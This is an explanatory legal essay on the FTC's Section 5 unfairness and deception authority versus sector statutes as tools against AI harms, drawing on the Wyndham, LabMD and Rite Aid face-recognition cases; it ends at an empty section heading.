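# General Unfairness Authority and Sector Statutes as Ways to Police Harmful AI Behavior

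## The FTC's unfairness test and how sector statutes differ from it

General unfairness authority is a government agency's power to stop a business practice because it does consumers more harm than good, even if no specific law names that practice. The main US agency with this power is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition across most of the economy. Its power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. The FTC has applied those words to furnace repairs, tractors, termite contracts and, in recent years, artificial intelligence.

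Congress has also passed many sector statutes, which set specific duties for named businesses, products or uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, does this for companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords. When an AI system does harm, the government's lawyers can look to Section 5 or to a sector statute. Section 5 covers almost any business, but to show that a practice is unfair, they must prove that it did more harm than good. A sector statute doesn't require that proof, but it applies only if the company and its conduct fall within the statute's definitions.

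### What the FTC has to prove

Congress wrote the FTC's unfairness test into law in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may count established public policy, meaning the values that legislatures and courts have written into law, as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main basis for its finding.

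The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone gets hurt. Congress also wrote that the FTC has no authority "unless" the three elements are present, which limits its power but leaves some room to argue about whether those elements are enough. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) discusses the FTC's suit against the data broker Kochava, in which one disputed point was what the FTC had to allege before it could challenge a practice as unfair.

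Most of the detail of the unfairness test comes from a letter that all five commissioners sent to two senators in December 1980, now known as the Unfairness Statement. The FTC (1980) wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money, and sometimes a risk to health or safety. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not either, though the commissioners allowed for extreme cases with a tangible injury. A complaint that a chatbot upset its users would therefore also need to allege a tangible injury. But a small loss to a large number of people is enough. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gives the example of the pest control company Orkin, which had sold lifetime termite protection at a fixed annual fee and in 1980 raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year. Orkin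 took in more than $7.5 million, and in 1986 the FTC found the practice unfair.

The commissioners expected consumers to avoid injury by shopping around and looking after themselves, and they meant to step in only where a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. In one of their examples, a furnace company's servicemen took a customer's furnace apart and refused to reassemble it until the customer bought parts or services. The commissioners conceded that consumers could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but they considered that too expensive to expect. Beales would not apply the unfairness test to harms that people knowingly accept, such as those from fast food and fast cars. In his view, only Congress should overrule those choices.

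A product can also harm people who never chose it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how RealPage, a company that sells automated tenant screening, attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson. He lost his chance at low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Careful shopping could not have protected him, because the landlord picked the software.

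The last element is whether a practice's benefits outweigh the injury it causes. The commissioners promised to condemn a practice only if it was "injurious in its net effects". They also agreed to count the burdens of a remedy, namely the company's expense, extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. Raji and colleagues, who drew their categories of failure from 283 reported cases between 2012 and 2021, point out that the weighing becomes very simple when a product does not work, because it then has little or no benefit. Their argument is strong against a broken screening tool but much weaker against the leading AI models of 2026, which do work and have large benefits.

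### The weighing in numbers

Suppose an app's design causes 300 injuries a year among its younger users, at $10,000 each, for a total of $3 million. The users could not reasonably avoid these injuries. An age check would cost the company $1 million a year and prevent half of them.

The FTC would challenge the practice of running the app without the check, so the comparison includes only what the check would change. The check would prevent 150 injuries, worth $1.5 million, and would cost the company $1 million. The injury exceeds the savings from omitting the check, so the practice is unfair.

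If the check instead cost $2 million, the company would save more by skipping it than the preventable injuries cost. The same conduct would then be lawful under the test, although 300 people would still suffer injuries totaling $3 million each year.

Small changes in the estimates can decide such a case. If 20,000 adults would give up the app rather than prove their age, each losing $30 worth of use, the cost of the $1 million age check rises by $600,000 to $1.6 million, and the FTC loses. If an expert witness persuades the judge that each adult would lose only $20 worth of use, the total falls to $1.4 million and the FTC wins.

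Which practice the FTC challenges matters at least as much. If the FTC had challenged the app as a whole, it would have had to weigh $3 million of injury against the app's benefits to all its users, and a popular app would easily pass that test. FTC lawyers therefore look for a missing safeguard with a known price.

### Deception, the other half of Section 5

The FTC can find a practice deceptive without weighing its harms against its benefits. The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. "Material" means that it matters to the consumer's decision. Beales describes deception as a shortcut through the unfairness test, in which the FTC may presume the result because false claims almost never have benefits worth counting and consumers cannot avoid an injury that the seller misled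 them about.

His account of the *International Harvester* case shows the limits of the shortcut. The company sold tractors that could spray fuel and cause an explosion, and it did not warn buyers. An administrative judge found both deception and unfairness, but the commissioners threw out the deception finding. They reasoned that, with an accident rate below 0.001 percent, the company's silence had not misled buyers about whether the tractors were fit for use, and that such a case required a cost-benefit analysis. After doing that analysis, they found the silence unfair because the injuries were severe, a warning cost almost nothing, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

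The same division applies to AI products. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children and it is not, the FTC can bring a deception case without weighing the chatbot's harms against its benefits. If the company made no such claim, the FTC will usually need to prove unfairness and offer evidence about what a safer design would have cost.

### How the test came about

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, Section 5 covered only "unfair methods of competition". Lawmakers decided against listing the forbidden practices because a list would go out of date and sellers would find ways around it. The Wheeler-Lea amendment of 1938 added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that the FTC protected consumers as well as competitors. For the next 25 years, according to Beales, the commissioners mostly ignored the "or" and called whatever offended them "unfair and deceptive".

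The FTC set out a test for unfairness in 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising. It asked whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court cited these factors with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). Sperry & Hutchinson sold trading stamps, which shops gave to customers to redeem for gifts, and the FTC had ordered the company to stop suppressing businesses that swapped and resold them. The Court held that the FTC could condemn a practice for its effect on consumers even if it did not harm competition. It also held that the agency could consider public values "like a court of equity", which decides by what is just when strict legal rules don't settle a case. But the Court declined to uphold the order, because the FTC had justified it on competition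 grounds and could not switch to consumer protection on appeal.

The commissioners acted on the encouragement despite the defeat. During the 1970s they treated the three factors as alternatives, so a practice could be unfair merely because it offended public policy, whatever its benefits. One proposal would have limited advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. The most famous proposal concerned children's television. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, describes it as a 1978 plan to limit advertisements for sugary foods, while Beales describes it as an attempt to ban all advertising directed at children. The *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "national nanny". Congress at one point withheld the FTC's funding, and the agency closed for several days.

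Beales and Riegel give different but compatible explanations for the FTC Improvements Act of 1980, in which Congress reduced the agency's authority over children's advertising, among other things. Beales blames the agency for overreaching by putting its commissioners' values in place of evidence. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, puts more weight on the businesses under investigation, which saw that the FTC's three-year authorization bill made it vulnerable and used the bill to persuade Congress to cut the agency back.

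The FTC issued its Unfairness Statement in December 1980. The commissioners centered the test on consumer injury and dropped the "unethical" factor, which they said they had never relied on by itself. They kept public policy mainly as evidence of injury, but reserved the right to rest a case on it when the policy was clear enough. A 1982 letter to Congress largely withdrew that reservation. Congress then eliminated it by statute in 1994, when it reauthorized the agency for the first time in fourteen years.

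Because Congress codified the test in 45(n), later commissioners cannot rewrite it as they could a policy statement. To use Section 5 against an AI product, they have to show an injury and weigh it, however reckless or distasteful they find the product.

### What the FTC can do to a company

An FTC consumer protection inquiry can begin with a civil investigative demand, which, like a subpoena, compels the recipient to provide documents, testimony or written answers. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, they can bring an administrative complaint or go straight to federal court. A company that fights an administrative complaint argues before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners, and only then before a federal court of appeals.

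A company can avoid litigation by signing a consent order, in which it accepts binding duties without admitting liability and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC takes public comments on the proposed order, usually for 30 days, before making it final. The duties can be broad, but they bind only the company that signed, and no court has ruled on the legal theory behind the order.

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually pays no civil penalty. Once it is under a final order, it can be fined up to $53,088 for each violation of that order, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. The FTC can also seek penalties from companies that were never party to a case if they knowingly engage in a practice it has already condemned in a decision against another company.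 It typically proves knowledge by showing that it had sent them a copy or synopsis of that decision. The decision must come from a contested proceeding, because the U.S. Code has excluded consent orders from this provision since 1994. If the FTC settles every case about a new technology, it therefore cannot use this provision to fine other companies for the same practices.

Refunds became much harder to get in 2021. For decades the FTC had gone to court under Section 13(b) of the Act, which mentions only injunctions, and lower courts had let it collect money as well. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* traces that practice to older Supreme Court decisions on the general powers of courts, and dates the first break in the consensus to 2019, when the Seventh Circuit overturned its own precedent. In the case that reached the Supreme Court, the FTC alleged that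 Scott Tucker had run a payday lending business through deceptive practices, and a district court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the justices unanimously reversed the award, holding that the power to seek a "permanent injunction" covers future conduct and does not include taking back past gains.

The FTC's remaining route to refunds is Section 19, under which it must first win a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". That standard suits swindlers better than AI developers who release careless designs in good faith, and many of the harder AI cases are likely to involve such developers. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC told a Senate committee in April that Section 13(b) had supplied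 the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases for forty years. It agreed that the Court had read the law correctly and said that Congress could fix the problem with new legislation.

The FTC can also write rules. A rule under Section 18 of the Act defines a particular practice as unfair or deceptive, and anyone who then knowingly breaks it owes civil penalties from the first violation. The procedure is demanding. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it must hold informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination for interested parties. Under the Section 18 text in the U.S. Code, its notice must go beyond what other agencies publish and include the exact text of the proposal, any alternatives, and the reasons for it. A rule that bans a practice as unfair rather than deceptive must also pass the three-element test. The Credit Practices Rule,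 which banned certain harsh terms in consumer loan contracts, took from 1975 to 1984, and an AI rule that took as long would probably address products no longer sold.

### State consumer protection acts

Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5. States fill most of this gap with consumer protection acts that are modeled on Section 5 but usually let both the state attorney general and injured consumers sue. State judges do not have to adopt the federal test, and some have kept a looser one. Sawchak (2012) criticizes North Carolina courts for judging unfairness by a list of adjectives and seldom explaining why the adjectives do or do not apply to the facts. He wanted the courts to adopt the federal requirement that the plaintiff could not reasonably have avoided the injury. An AI company whose conduct passes the federal test may still lose before a state judge who asks whether the conduct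 was oppressive.

State law also helps the FTC get around the loss of refunds. In April 2026 the agency and the Maryland attorney general settled a case against Lindsay Automotive Group, a car dealership chain they accused of advertising false prices. More than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds, and the state will administer the refunds and the penalty.

### The parts of a sector statute

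A sector statute specifies who is covered, what event triggers a duty, what the duty is, and what the remedy is. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which addresses sexual images published without consent, requires certain online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC enforces this requirement.

Enforcers of such a law don't have to put a dollar value on the victim's injury or ask whether the platform's other services outweigh it, because Congress did that weighing when it passed the law. Many sector statutes also have stronger remedies than Section 5. Congress often treats a violation of the statute as a violation of an FTC trade regulation rule, which brings civil penalties for a first offense. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act,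 which governs online sales, among the laws that carry these penalties. Some sector statutes set their own penalty amounts, and some include a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for an agency.

This clarity limits the statute's coverage. A company just outside the definition has no duties under the statute, even if its conduct closely resembles a covered company's.

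### Why lawmakers choose one or the other

Legal scholars call a command a rule if its content is fixed in advance, and a standard if a judge or agency supplies the content afterwards. "Do not exceed 55 miles an hour" is a rule and "drive reasonably" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic comparison. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to gather the facts and settle the details beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. Which takes less work overall depends mainly on how often the conduct occurs. If thousands of companies face the same situation every day, a rule saves effort because the answer is worked out only once. If the situation is rare or varied, most of the effort spent on a detailed rule is wasted.

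Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 each time. The standard is cheaper in total for the first 90 applications, and the rule is cheaper from the 91st on. After 1,000 applications, the standard has cost about $101 million and the rule about $11 million.

Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to follow it. A rule that companies can look up may therefore prevent harm that a standard would only punish later. He also warns against equating rules with simplicity, since a rule can be intricate and a standard crude. Complaints that rules catch too much or too little are often about how much detail the rules contain.

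Section 5 unfairness is a standard, and most sector statutes consist largely of rules. On Kaplow's reasoning, a new and changing technology would start under the standard, and Congress would write rules for the harms that turned out to be common. A contested FTC decision speeds this up by fixing part of what the standard means for later companies. A settlement does so only informally, through lawyers who read the consent order and advise their clients to act as if it applied to them.

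### Four questions to ask of either kind of law

Whether Section 5 or a sector statute can address a given AI harm depends partly on which companies and injuries it covers. Section 5 does not cover banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers such as telephone companies, or most nonprofits, and its unfairness test applies to injuries to consumers. Sector statutes often cover the deployer, the company that uses an AI tool on customers or applicants, but not the developer that built it.

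A company accused of unfairness can argue that it lacked fair notice. The Constitution requires that a party could have known its conduct might be unlawful before the government punishes it. The company may also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim power over matters of great economic or political weight. Sector statutes are less exposed to both arguments because Congress has addressed the subject directly, though federal law may preempt, or displace, a state law.

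A company may have had all the notice the Constitution requires and still not know which safeguard to build. The company in the invented case could have read 45(n) carefully and learned nothing about age checks. To decide whether to build one, it would have needed good estimates of the injuries, the cost of the check and the number of adults who would leave.

General-purpose models are AI models that can do many kinds of task, most of which their developers did not choose in advance. One model may draft a letter, rank job applicants and write software for three different customers. A sector statute might cover only the ranking of applicants, while Section 5 can apply to all three tasks. The FTC then has to challenge a specific practice, such as releasing the model without a certain safeguard, or else weigh the injury against all the model's benefits. The FTC faces a similar problem with AI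 agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or using websites. Section 5 applies to persons, partnerships and corporations, so when an agent does something that no employee ordered, the FTC's case has to be about what the company did or failed to do beforehand.

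## Data security cases: what courts required of the FTC

The FTC has used Section 5 against careless data security since the early 2000s. No general federal law set rules for how companies protected the personal information they stored, though Congress had passed narrower laws for financial firms, health care and children's websites. The agency's first data security case was a deception case against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had accidentally disclosed the email addresses of people taking Prozac. It ended in a consent order in 2002. From 2005 the FTC also treated weak security as unfair, which let it pursue companies that had promised nothing about security.

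The FTC had brought nearly 60 data security cases by July 2016, according to *In the Matter of LabMD, Inc.* (Ramirez, 2016), an opinion by Edith Ramirez, then its chairwoman. The great majority ended in consent orders. The commissioners asked whether a company's precautions were reasonable, given the sensitivity and amount of its data, the size of its business and the price of the available tools. They did not demand perfect security, and a breach alone did not prove a violation.

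Some lawyers now want to copy this approach for AI. It reached the appeals courts only because the hotel group Wyndham and LabMD, a small laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer, refused to settle.

### The break-ins at Wyndham

*Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) was decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels and connected their computers to its own network in Phoenix. The FTC alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text. It also alleged that one hotel's user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that built the software, and that another hotel's operating system had gone more than three years without a security update. The judges had to accept these allegations as true at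 that stage of the case.

Hackers first got into Wyndham's network through a Phoenix hotel in April 2008. They guessed logins and passwords until they reached an administrator's account, then sent details of more than 500,000 accounts to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 they returned and took card details of about 50,000 customers. Wyndham noticed two months later, when customers complained of fraudulent charges, and then found malware from the first attack on the computers of more than thirty hotels. In late 2009 hackers took the card details of another 69,000 customers, and Wyndham learned of the theft from a credit card company. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud losses.

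The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging unfairness and deception. The deception claim was based on Wyndham's privacy policy, which had promised encryption and firewalls. The trial judge denied Wyndham's motion to dismiss the case, and Wyndham appealed on the unfairness claim.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. The court replied that a company can be liable for a foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly, and that Wyndham could not plausibly call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would be able to sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. The court answered that a supermarket would not deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that could have foreseen a fraud could not defeat an unfairness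 claim merely by showing that a fraudster typed the prompts.

### Did the narrower data laws displace Section 5?

Wyndham based its main argument against the FTC's power on more recent laws. Congress had ordered the FTC to write data rules for children's websites in 1998, for financial institutions in 1999 and for the disposal of consumer data in 2003. Wyndham said these grants would be "inexplicable" if the agency already had general power over data security. Wyndham relied on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. Congress had passed six tobacco laws during decades in which that agency denied having power over tobacco.

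The Third Circuit judges thought the tobacco case offered a much stronger argument that later laws had limited an agency's authority. Under its statute the FDA would have had to ban tobacco products, and Congress had plainly chosen to regulate them instead. Wyndham could point to no such conflict between Section 5 and the privacy laws. Each of those laws also expanded the FTC's authority. The children's law let it write rules by the ordinary procedure instead of the slow one in Section 18. The financial law required it to guard against "substantial harm or inconvenience", which is easier to show than substantial injury. The credit reporting law extended its reach to people outside its usual jurisdiction. Unlike Section 5, all three laws also required the FTC to write rules.

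Wyndham also pointed out that the FTC had told Congress in 1998 and 2000 that it could not require companies to adopt "fair information practice policies". The judges read those statements as being about broader duties, such as letting people see and correct their records, which would apply even when nobody had been injured.

On this reasoning, an AI company would have to show that Congress meant to allow the conduct the FTC was attacking. Pointing to a law against one particular AI harm would not be enough. The company might do better with the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court has strengthened since 2015. Wyndham raised a version of it only in a late letter, and only to argue that the judges owed the FTC's views no deference.

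### How much warning Wyndham was due

Wyndham also argued that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. The FTC had no data security rule for hotels, and the company said the Constitution entitled it to know the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty".

Courts apply that strict test in some cases, such as when an agency punishes a company under the agency's own reading of a regulation and the judges defer to that reading. An agency may pick any reasonable interpretation and may change it after an election, so its choice is harder to predict than a judge's. But Wyndham insisted seven times during the lawsuit that the FTC had issued no interpretation worthy of deference. The judges accepted this and reasoned that if they were to interpret Section 5 themselves, Wyndham was entitled to notice of the statute's meaning rather than of the FTC's interpretation.

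The fair notice standard is lenient for a civil law that regulates business, which fails only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The judges held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. The wording of 45(n) gave Wyndham notice that the legal test would weigh probable harm to customers against the cost of better security. The judges conceded that some cases would be close, but said the Constitution does not protect companies from having to judge close cases.

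Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, not merely weak ones. The judges wrote that after the second break-in, the company must have seen that a court could rule against it. They also cited a 2007 FTC guidebook that recommended firewalls, encryption and strong passwords, and printed a table comparing the complaint against Wyndham with the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor. All the allegations in the older complaint had close counterparts in the newer one.

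Wyndham settled in December 2015 and accepted obligations lasting twenty years, including yearly audits of how it protected card data. No court decided whether Wyndham's security practices had been unfair.

The distinction between the statute and the agency's reading of it has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, an AI company that the FTC sues for unfairness should usually expect only the weaker kind of notice.

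### Consent orders as precedent

The judges put more weight on the FTC's old complaints than on its consent orders, because a complaint at least showed other companies which practices the commissioners believed to be unlawful. Companies that sign consent orders admit nothing, and the terms deal with the future. The judges agreed with Wyndham that such orders "were of little use" for working out what Section 5 specifically required. At the hearing, they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult these documents for guidance, and its lawyer could offer no examples.

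The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the FTC's settlements work much like common law, which judges build up case by case. They observe that more than fifteen years of privacy enforcement had produced almost no judicial decisions, yet companies looked to the settlements when deciding how to handle personal information. Hartzog and Solove returned to the subject in a later article, after Wyndham and LabMD had challenged the agency. According to a reply by Semendyai (2016), they wanted the FTC to expand its role and maintained that the settlement documents gave companies fair notice.

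Critics reject the comparison. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that the FTC's procedure is so unlike ordinary litigation that it probably produces different law. In a lawsuit, each side attacks the other's argument and a judge explains the decision, but a settlement gives other companies no such explanation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, adds that other companies cannot tell from an order which of the listed failures mattered most.

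Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about how lawyers behave. A careful lawyer who read the CardSystems complaint would have told a client to fix its passwords. But the complaint showed only what the FTC was willing to sue over, and companies settle for reasons that have little to do with who is right. LabMD, which fought the FTC instead of settling, stopped operating in January 2014 and blamed the cost of the investigation and litigation.

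Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, shares the critics' worry about due process and proposes that the FTC treat a company's lack of a data security policy as the unfair practice. Any company could understand that duty, but it could also satisfy it with a policy that nobody enforced. LabMD had written policies that would have prevented its leak if anyone had followed them.

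### The file that leaked from LabMD

Around 2005, LabMD's billing manager installed LimeWire, a program for swapping music and videos over the internet, on her work computer, against company policy. She set the program to share her entire documents folder, which by 2007 contained a 1,718-page file on about 9,300 people. The file listed their names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes, including codes for HIV and herpes tests. Between two and five million people used the file-sharing network at any one time.

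Tiversa, a security company, found and downloaded the file in February 2008, then tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD declined, and in 2009 Tiversa passed the file to the FTC with a false claim that several other people had downloaded it. In 2013 the FTC charged that LabMD's practices, "taken together", failed to provide reasonable security. Ramirez found ample evidence for the charge. At least six employees used "labmd" as their password, the company gave its staff essentially no security training, and it had never deleted any of the data it had collected on more than 750,000 patients.

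### Whether a risk counts as an injury

Nobody could identify a person whom the leak had hurt. The administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, therefore dismissed the case in November 2015. He read "likely to cause" in 45(n) to mean a high probability, and concluded that the FTC's lawyers had proved at best that harm was possible. He also held that distress over leaked medical information was not a substantial injury if nobody had lost money or faced a danger to their health.

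The commissioners reversed him on both points. Ramirez wrote that disclosing someone's medical information is a substantial injury in itself, citing the many federal and state laws that protect such records. She also held that a "significant risk" of further injury was enough, and that the FTC should consider both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a grave harm could count. She assessed the risk as it stood while the file was exposed. She gave little weight to what happened afterwards, because victims of identity theft can seldom trace it to a source and LabMD had never warned the 9,300 people in the file. One of the FTC's expert witnesses had testified that, with millions of people on the network, even a one-in-a-million chance of a download would lead to many downloads over weeks or months.

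In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order while the company appealed. The judges doubted that 45(n) covered purely emotional or reputational harm, and wrote that they did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. They also noted that years had passed without evidence that anyone had misused the file. At that stage, they had to decide only whether LabMD had raised a serious legal question. In its final decision in 2018, the court assumed that the FTC was right about the injury and decided the case on other grounds. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment on the case, argues that the decision added to the confusion about the extent of the agency's power.

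The disagreement matters for AI because some of the feared harms are severe but improbable. Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a fraud that would cost consumers $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million. On Ramirez's approach, the FTC could challenge a developer that skipped a $1 million safeguard, even if the fraud never happened. On the reading that the appeals judges favored in 2016, a 1 percent chance is not "likely" whatever the size of the loss, so the FTC could not act on the risk alone.

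Ramirez relied partly on *International Harvester*, the tractor case. Accidents were very rare, but the company had sold a great many tractors, and some buyers had already died or suffered severe burns. The FTC therefore had much less doubt that someone would get hurt than it would have about a single event that might never occur. Her other example, a 1973 case, is closer to the invented fraud. A company had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that could put them in the hands of small children, and the FTC called this unfair although no child had yet been injured.

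### Why the court threw out the order

The commissioners had ordered LabMD to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, and to have an outside professional assess the program every two years for twenty years. By the time of the appeal, LabMD had less than $5,000 in cash and kept its patient records on an unplugged computer in a locked room.

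In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Tjoflat, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, vacated the FTC's order. A company that disobeys an FTC order faces heavy penalties, so the order must make clear what it forbids, and this one did not prohibit any specific act. He imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's program lacked some measure, "x", with each side's expert disagreeing about whether a reasonable program needs it. The order gives the judge no basis for deciding which expert is correct, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the "clear and convincing" evidence that a contempt finding requires. If the judge orders x anyway, he has rewritten the order at a hearing meant to enforce it. The FTC could then return for "y" and "z", until the judge was in effect managing the company on the agency's behalf.

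Tjoflat thought the FTC could have issued a narrower, easily enforceable order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

"Reasonable", a standard juries apply in negligence cases, is clear enough to hold a company liable but too vague for an order, because a company that misjudges what is reasonable usually faces fines only once it is under an order. The FTC can therefore open a case under the broad standard, but by the time it asks for an order it must say exactly what the company must do.

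Tjoflat also wrote that a practice is unfair only if it offends a policy already established in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. He supposed that the FTC had drawn its standard for LabMD from the common law of negligence. His requirement of an established policy is hard to reconcile with 45(n), which bars the agency from resting a case mainly on public policy. The requirement did not affect the result, since he assumed for argument's sake that LabMD's conduct was unfair. But a company could quote it against an unfairness claim over a new AI practice that existing law does not address.

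### Specific duties in rules and orders

The Safeguards Rule specifies much of what the LabMD order left open. The FTC wrote it under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 financial law that Wyndham had cited. The rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers. The original 2002 version, much like the LabMD order, required an employee in charge, a risk assessment and safeguards to match. In 2021 the FTC added more specific measures. Covered companies generally must encrypt customer information and require a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies that don't monitor their systems continuously must have someone test them with a simulated attack every year. Companies must also delete a customer's information within two years of last using it to serve that customer, with some exceptions.

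The current rule covers only financial institutions, so it would not have applied to LabMD, a cancer laboratory, or Wyndham, a hotel chain. If it had applied, the FTC could have challenged LabMD for keeping patient data for years with no policy for deleting it, and would not have needed to argue about the value of privacy or the odds of identity theft. Wyndham's storage of card numbers in readable form would have been just as easy to challenge.

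In January 2020 the FTC also announced "new and improved" data security consent orders, which still required a general security program but added specific safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020), a post by critics of the agency, acknowledges that the orders are more specific but objects that neither they nor the complaints contain any legal analysis, and that companies face as much pressure to settle as before. The new orders partly meet Tjoflat's objection, because a judge can check whether a company trained its staff last year. They give other companies less guidance, since a list of remedies for one company does not show which of its failures made its conduct unfair.

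In the Eleventh Circuit, an order to make an AI system "reasonably safe" would probably fail for the same reason as LabMD's. If the FTC later complained that a chatbot lacked a filter for a certain kind of request, the company could present an expert who considered the filter unnecessary, and the order would give the judge no standard for deciding. An enforceable order would set requirements that a judge can check. It might require the company to test each new version against a fixed set of harmful requests before release, to keep records of its AI agents' actions for at least a year after they occur, and to have a person approve any payment above a set amount. Such terms would go out of date quickly, and FTC orders commonly last twenty years. The agency can reopen an order through its own procedure when circumstances change, but under Tjoflat's ruling it could not ask a judge to add new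 terms at a penalty hearing.

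## Rite Aid's face recognition and biometric privacy statutes

In December 2023 the FTC applied the unfairness test to an AI system's mistakes. The drugstore chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it did so without reasonable care in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. Employees accused, searched and ejected customers the software had confused with someone else.

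The FTC's theory came from its data security cases, in which a company treated customers unfairly by skipping affordable precautions. At Rite Aid, the harm came from the company's own employees acting on the software's alerts, rather than from a hacker.

### How the watchlist worked

According to the FTC's (2023) complaint, Rite Aid and its software vendors built a database of pictures of "persons of interest", mostly people the company suspected of crimes in its stores. The pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones, driver's licenses and occasionally news reports. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

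Cameras captured the faces of customers as they entered or moved through a store, and the software compared them with the database. Each comparison produced a confidence score, a number rating how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received both pictures on their phones with an instruction. For most people in the database, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

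Rite Aid never calculated its system's error rate. Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts, because so few customers are on the list. Suppose 100,000 people visit the stores in a day and 20 of them are on the list. If the software spots all 20 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent customers, employees receive about 120 alerts, and about 100 concern the wrong person.

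The FTC could still show that many alerts were wrong. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores. A store in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles.

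Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". When an alert told employees only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing.

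The FTC alleged that these errors fell most heavily on Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, compared with about 40 percent of the stores with face recognition. Alerts in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. This evidence is indirect. The FTC gave no error rates by race because Rite Aid had never measured them, and it did not charge discrimination as a separate unfair practice.

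### The safeguards Rite Aid skipped

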